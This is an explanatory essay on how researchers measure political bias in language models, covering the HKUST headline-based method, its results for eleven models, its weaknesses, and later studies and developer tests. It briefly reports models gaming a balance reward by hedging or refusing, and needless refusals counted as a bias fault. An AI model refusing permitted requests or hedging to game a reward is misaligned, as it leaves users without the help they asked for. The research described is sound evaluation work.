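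A model's headlines can also be equally distant from the pro and anti anchors in two ways. They might all be bland and resemble neither set of anchors much. Or half of them might have a similarity of 0.9 to the pro anchors and 0.6 to the anti anchors, while the other half had the reverse. Both averages would then be 0.75 and the score would be zero, although every headline was one-sided. Whether the model is neutral in this second case depends on whether a reader sees one headline or many.

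Bang and colleagues had each model write its own anchors because models differ in their knowledge of a topic. A model trained partly on Arabic text may write about different countries and institutions from one trained mainly on English, so one model's anchors might not cover what the other writes. The formulas assume that the pro and anti anchors are equally extreme, but the researchers concede that this may not be true of anchors a model writes itself.

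Phan, Kim and colleagues later used a similar idea to train a model in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning response. It then rated the trained model's responses on a five-point scale between the two, and the midpoint earned the highest reward. Because a model could reach the midpoint by hedging or refusing, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced but unhelpful response earned nothing.

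### Measuring what a model mentions

Two models can take the same side on an issue but emphasize different aspects of it. One might present same-sex marriage as a matter for the courts, and another as a matter of equal treatment. Bang and colleagues call this framing, following the political scientist Robert Entman, who defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text.

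The researchers treat writing as a two-step process in which the model first selects a content, C, and a style, S, and then turns both into words. Nobody can observe C and S directly, so the researchers infer them from the finished headlines, using separate tools for each. This is a simplification, since a word such as "gunman" carries both information and tone, but it lets them report content and style separately.

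The first tool for measuring content is a list of 15 frames from *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014). The list includes economics, morality, fairness and equality, constitutionality, crime and justice, security, health and safety, cultural identity, public opinion and "other". Boydstun and colleagues wanted to follow how frames spread from one policy area to another, so they needed categories general enough to fit any issue. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) labelled the framing of several thousand news articles on three policy issues in *The Media Frames Corpus*.

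In the HKUST study, the researchers prompt GPT-3.5 with the list of frames and a batch of headlines, and it assigns each headline one or more frames. They can then calculate how often a model uses each frame on a given topic. A headline's frame does not determine its stance, because a headline about morality can be for or against same-sex marriage.

General frames leave out detail, so the second tool counts the names in the headlines. A named-entity recogniser, a model trained to find names in text, picks out people, places, organisations and some other named things, such as laws. For each topic, the researchers take the names that appear most often in a model's headlines and compare their frequency with the average across all eleven models. They treat frequent mention as emphasis. On same-sex marriage, for instance, the Supreme Court appeared nearly twice as often in the smaller Llama 2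 model's headlines as the average.

### Measuring how a model describes it

The first measure of style is the sentiment that a headline expresses towards each frequently named entity. A classifier trained on political news labels this sentiment positive, negative or neutral. Each entity needs its own score because a headline can be positive about one and negative about another. For example, a headline that celebrates the end of a ban on same-sex marriage is positive about the couples and negative about the ban.

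The other measure is the percentage of a model's headlines that have biased wording. The researchers classify each headline as biased or unbiased using a classifier fine-tuned on BABE, a collection of sentences that experts labelled the same way. The percentage doesn't show which side the wording favours, so it has to be combined with the stance and sentiment results.

The complete method therefore produces several results for each model and issue:

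| Question | What the researchers measure | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which side does it take, and how strongly? | Similarity to pro and anti anchors | Sentence-BERT |
| Which aspects of the issue does it mention? | Share of headlines using each of 15 frames | GPT-3.5 |
| Whom and what does it name? | Frequency of names | Named-entity recogniser |
| How does it portray them? | Sentiment towards each name | Sentiment classifier |
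| Is the wording loaded? | Share of headlines with biased wording | Classifier trained on BABE |

Bang and colleagues do not combine these measures into one number. This makes models harder to rank, but users can see what a bias consists of, which was one of the group's reasons for abandoning questionnaires.

### Why compare models with each other?

Framing has no obvious equivalent to stance's midpoint between two anchors. The researchers could not say that a model mentions crime too often when writing about immigration without knowing how often it should. Bang and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to design a reliable reference for what a model should say and how it should say it, so they compared the models with one another.

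In its earlier work on news, the group could compare generated summaries with neutral ones written by experts. *NeuS* took its articles from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right-wing reports of an event and has experts write a neutral summary. To score a generated summary, Lee and colleagues first removed the words that also appeared in the experts' version. They then looked up the remaining words in a dictionary of emotional ratings, kept those that were clearly positive or negative, and added up their ratings for emotional intensity.

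The score excludes the shared words because negative language is not always biased. A neutral report of a terrorist attack will contain grim words, and a score that penalised them would rate reports that played the attack down as less biased. The corrected score agreed with human judgements of which of two summaries was more biased in 80% of 50 cases. The judges were not US nationals and considered themselves impartial between American parties.

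This works because each summary is about a particular event, for which experts have written a neutral version. A prompt for headlines about immigration does not specify an event, so there is no neutral version to subtract. To write one, the HKUST researchers would have had to decide how much attention immigration's economic effects deserve compared with crime or fairness, and people disagree about that for political reasons. A fixed answer would have put one group's values into the measure, which the researchers had tried to avoid since their work on classifiers.

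However, comparing a model with the average can show only that its framing is unusual, not that it is wrong. Any slant that all eleven models share is part of the average, so this comparison won't detect it.

Phan and colleagues avoid this by giving a model the same request about two subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. A judge model then checks the two responses for differences in treatment, such as caveats that appear in only one. Their training raised the consistency of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 20.9% to 61.5% on this test, while GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. The test doesn't require a correct frame for either subject, but somebody has to decide which subjects are counterparts. One published example pairs Islam with Christianity, and people who think the two deserve different criticisms would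 not accept unequal treatment as proof of bias.

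## What did the measure find in eleven models, and how far can it be trusted?

### The results

Bang and colleagues measured eleven models' stances on ten issues and labelled only 12 of the 110 stances neutral. The models date from 2023 and newer ones have replaced them, so these results don't describe current models.

The models tended to take the liberal side on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, but individual models were conservative on other issues. Falcon-40B, for example, was liberal on same-sex marriage and conservative on immigration and reproductive rights. These are some of the scores that Bang and colleagues quote:

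| Model | Issue | Stance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Same-sex marriage | Support | 23% |
| Falcon-40B | Same-sex marriage | Support | 19% |
| Llama-2-13B | Immigration | Opposition | 14% |
| Llama-2-13B | Reproductive rights | Support | 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Same-sex marriage | Support | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | Death penalty | Opposition | 3.2% |

In their introduction, Bang and colleagues describe the models as more liberal on reproductive rights and more conservative on immigration. Their results do not support the claim about reproductive rights, because five models were in favour, five were against and one was neutral, and the average strength was only 3.07%. Immigration was also one of the issues on which the models differed most.

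Larger models were not reliably more neutral. Yi-6B was neutral on four of the ten issues and had the lowest average score of any model, 4.77%. The classifier found biased wording in 1.9% of its headlines, compared with 3.8% for Yi-34B. Models from the same family could also disagree, as the two Llama 2 models did on three issues. Both Llama 2 models supported same-sex marriage, but the larger one's score was seven times as high. Legalisation was mentioned in 32% of the larger model's headlines on the subject, compared with 15% of the smaller one's.

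The headlines focused heavily on the United States. On average, "US" was among the ten most-named entities 27% of the time, and most models' headlines about immigration also mentioned Trump often. The choice of topics partly explains this, since gun control and healthcare reform are long-running American disputes. The UAE featured prominently in the Arabic-English model Jais's headlines on 64% of topics. Despite Yi's Chinese training data, only one of its headlines focused on China, and it was about drug prices.

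Jais also best shows why wording should be measured separately from stance. Its stances were relatively weak, but the classifier found biased wording in 18.8% of its headlines on the death penalty, compared with 0.5% on same-sex marriage.

### Objections to the score

Each model writes its own anchors, so the models are not scored against the same standard. In the invented example above, milder anti anchors that raised the second average from 0.60 to 0.70 would have cut the score from 15% to 5%, even with the same ordinary headlines. A model trained to avoid hostile language might well write mild headlines against same-sex marriage, which would make it look more neutral than it is. This could explain part of the gap between the two Llama 2 models, though they also wrote headlines about legalisation at different rates, which suggests that their ordinary headlines differed too.

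Bang and colleagues knowingly accepted the risk of unequal anchors so that each set would reflect what its model knew. They might have kept that advantage and still measured every model against the same anchors by pooling all eleven sets. Because the score uses only the nearest anchor, each headline could still have been matched to an anchor on its own subject.

Bang and colleagues do not discuss the problem that a true report can count as support. They cite "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" as evidence of Llama-2-13B's support, though the headline states a fact about the United States. This is defensible up to a point, because choosing which facts to report is part of framing. But courts and parliaments in many countries have legalised same-sex marriage in recent decades, so a fair news service would also have published many such headlines, and the score does not adjust for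 that. Bang and colleagues do concede that they ignored hallucination (false statements generated by a model), so an invented ruling counts as much as a real one.

Advocacy was sometimes hard to distinguish from reporting even in the anchors. The paper gives "Same-Sex Couples Finally Able to Marry After Long Battle for Equality" as an example of both a pro anchor and Llama-2-13B's ordinary output.

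On climate change, the midpoint is a bad standard, because a model would have to stand halfway between advocates and deniers to count as neutral. A model that accurately reported that human activity is warming the planet would probably score as biased. Llama-2-13B and Solar both leaned strongly towards the advocates, but the score does not show whether they were accurate, slanted or both. Most models also had their highest rates of biased wording on this topic, so some of them were probably doing more than reporting the science. Bang and colleagues concede that two poles may not cover every view on an issue, but they do not concede that the midpoint between them can be wrong.

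The large samples also help explain why so few results were neutral. With the same spread as in the invented example, a score would have to exceed about 9% to be significant with ten headlines, 2.3% with a hundred and 0.7% with a thousand. Llama-2-13B's 7.4% on reproductive rights could have counted as neutral in a study with only ten headlines. The models also wrote their headlines ten at a time, and headlines from the same reply are unlikely to be independent, which can make a small difference look more significant than it is. Setting a minimum score for bias in advance would have avoided much of this problem.

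### Do larger models lean further left?

Later researchers have disagreed about how a model's size affects its political leaning. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool. They converted each model's agreement with the parties into a hypothetical parliament and calculated the average position of its seats, where 0% is the centre and 100% means every seat went to the party furthest left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters leaned left by 9% on average, those with 32 billion by 14%, and the largest by 22%.

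Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found that size made little difference among open models trained to follow instructions. They used 89 political statements and 30 versions of the prompt to collect 88,110 responses from eleven models. These included the Llama 2 and Falcon models that the HKUST group had compared. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four methods, including an analysis of whether models wrote more like Democratic or Republican members of Congress. Among the Llama 2 models, he ranked the 7B version as the least biased, followed by the 13B and then the 70B. This order agrees with the HKUST result on same-sex marriage, but a ranking does not show how large the differences were.

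One reason for the disagreement may be that small models answer political questions almost at random, which puts them near the centre. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using 300 combinations of wording, format and language for each condition. They checked how often individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On economic questions, the smallest Gemma model's figure was 50%, so its central position was not evidence of moderate views. The figure rose to 71% for the largest Gemma model, and from 55% for the smallest Qwen model to 67% for the largest.

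Something similar could have happened with Yi-6B. If the words "pro" and "anti" have little effect on the anchors a small model writes, the two sets will be similar and its score will be close to zero, whatever its ordinary headlines are like. Yi-6B's low rate of biased wording counts somewhat against this explanation, because that figure does not depend on the anchors. Dividing each model's score by the distance between its two sets of anchors would help distinguish neutrality from failure to follow instructions.

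Studies agree more about the effect of instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Faulborn and colleagues found that it moved all three open model families they tested to the left. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed models on a scale derived from a survey of US voters, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Instruction tuning moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 by 1.0. All eleven models in the HKUST study had been instruction-tuned, so the tuning may have contributed to their liberal lean.

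### How much depends on the prompt and its language?

Bang and colleagues concede that their findings are limited to headlines. They also used only one wording of the prompt, so their thousand headlines per topic show how much a model's output varies by chance, but not how much it would change if a user worded the request differently.

A model's measured leaning can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. In the study by Faulborn and colleagues, the untuned Llama-2-7B leaned moderately left when they asked for its opinion and strongly right when they asked it to "please respond". Instruction-tuned models leaned left more consistently, but their answers could still be inconsistent. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed both that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support and that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for.

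Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes. They asked the questions directly, added an opposing argument, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same under every method. Changing the language had the greatest effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used.

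Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, examined the effect of language in more detail. They measured only stance, but suggest that future work could use the HKUST framework to study framing as well. They drew 60 political issues from about 13,000 American and Chinese news articles and inserted them into requests such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". Each of four models answered 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every response as supportive, neutral, critical or a refusal. The table combines their categories for mild and strong support, and likewise for criticism.

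| Model | Supportive on China-related issues, English | Same, Chinese | Critical on US-related issues, English | Same, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

All four models, including the two American ones, were much more supportive on China-related issues when prompted in Chinese. Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts make models less supportive of the United States, but these totals show this only for DeepSeek and Qwen. The totals are a rough guide because supporting some of the US-related issues, such as closer ties between China and Russia, is not pro-American.

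The effect of a model's origin seems to depend on the subject. Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek took China's side on all five questions about Chinese policy, while most other models opposed it. Exler and colleagues found no significant difference by origin on German election issues, but they compared only one Chinese model with one similar American model. The HKUST researchers also studied mostly domestic issues, and they prompted in English, so they could easily have missed differences like those Lim and Röttger found.

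The two studies also report very different rates of neutrality. Lim and Röttger classified 43% to 67% of responses as neutral, depending on the model, language and country, while the HKUST group found neutrality in 11% of cases. Newer models and different issues may explain some of the gap, but the studies also defined neutrality differently. Lim and Röttger counted individual texts that were balanced, whereas the HKUST group tested whether a thousand headlines leaned to one side on average. A model that usually writes balanced texts but occasionally writes a supportive one could be mostly neutral by the first definition and biased by the second.

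### What should count as neutral?

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked users to judge the political slant of models' answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of responses from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left, as Harrison reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). When the researchers told models to be neutral, users saw less bias and trusted the answers more.

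These perceptions do not match the other measures well. Users saw Google's models as the least slanted and those of Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In Rozado's combined ranking, two of Google's Gemini models were among the most biased and xAI's Grok was among the least. The studies may have tested different versions, but it would be unwise to call one company's models more biased than another's without naming the measure.

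Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the concept of political bias is itself unclear, because bias means a departure from neutrality and political neutrality has no clear definition. They prefer to measure ideology by comparing models with people, and asked 43 models to respond to congressional bills, Supreme Court cases and survey questions. On the main dimension that separates the parties in Congress, most models looked moderate. On the voter survey, every model was on the Democratic side. A model's position therefore depends partly on whom the researchers compare it with.

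They also found that a model can be moderate on average but far from moderate on individual issues. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. This finding supports the HKUST group's decision to measure issues separately, although it comes from comparing models with voters instead of with the group's midpoint between two anchors.

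A comparison with voters does not show where a model ought to stand. If most voters held a false belief about the climate, a model that matched them would also be wrong. Hall acknowledges a similar weakness in measuring perceptions, since users may see a correct answer as slanted. He also points out that a neutral tone can reinforce the status quo, and advises companies to decide which values they will not be neutral about. Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, goes further and says that researchers who treat left-leaning tendencies as a problem are arguing against alignment, which aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. His objection is reasonable where a left-leaning answer is the accurate one, but much weaker on a question such as school vouchers, where honest and harmless people disagree.

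Bang and colleagues worried that political bias in models could polarise society. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models told to argue for one side moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no persuasive effect when the models had no such instructions. A model's default lean may therefore matter less than what someone tells it to argue, at least over a single conversation.

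### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Developers have had to choose working definitions of neutrality. In July 2025, a US executive order sought to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). That October, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction".

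OpenAI's test used 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five faults the test checked for: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating the model's own opinion, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had 30% less bias than its earlier models and that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any. Its models still had moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*.

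This definition avoids part of the problem with the HKUST midpoint, because a model can state a fact about the climate without committing any of the five faults. It also counts needless refusals, which a headline test would miss. But a grader must still judge how much coverage each side deserves, and the grader here was one of the company's own models.

Models can be poor judges of political text. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Simpler judgements may be more reliable. Lim and Röttger's judge only classified whether a text supported a named issue, and it agreed well with human labels (F1 of 0.81).

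Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade pairs of responses for even-handedness, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade responses to a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the responses sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.
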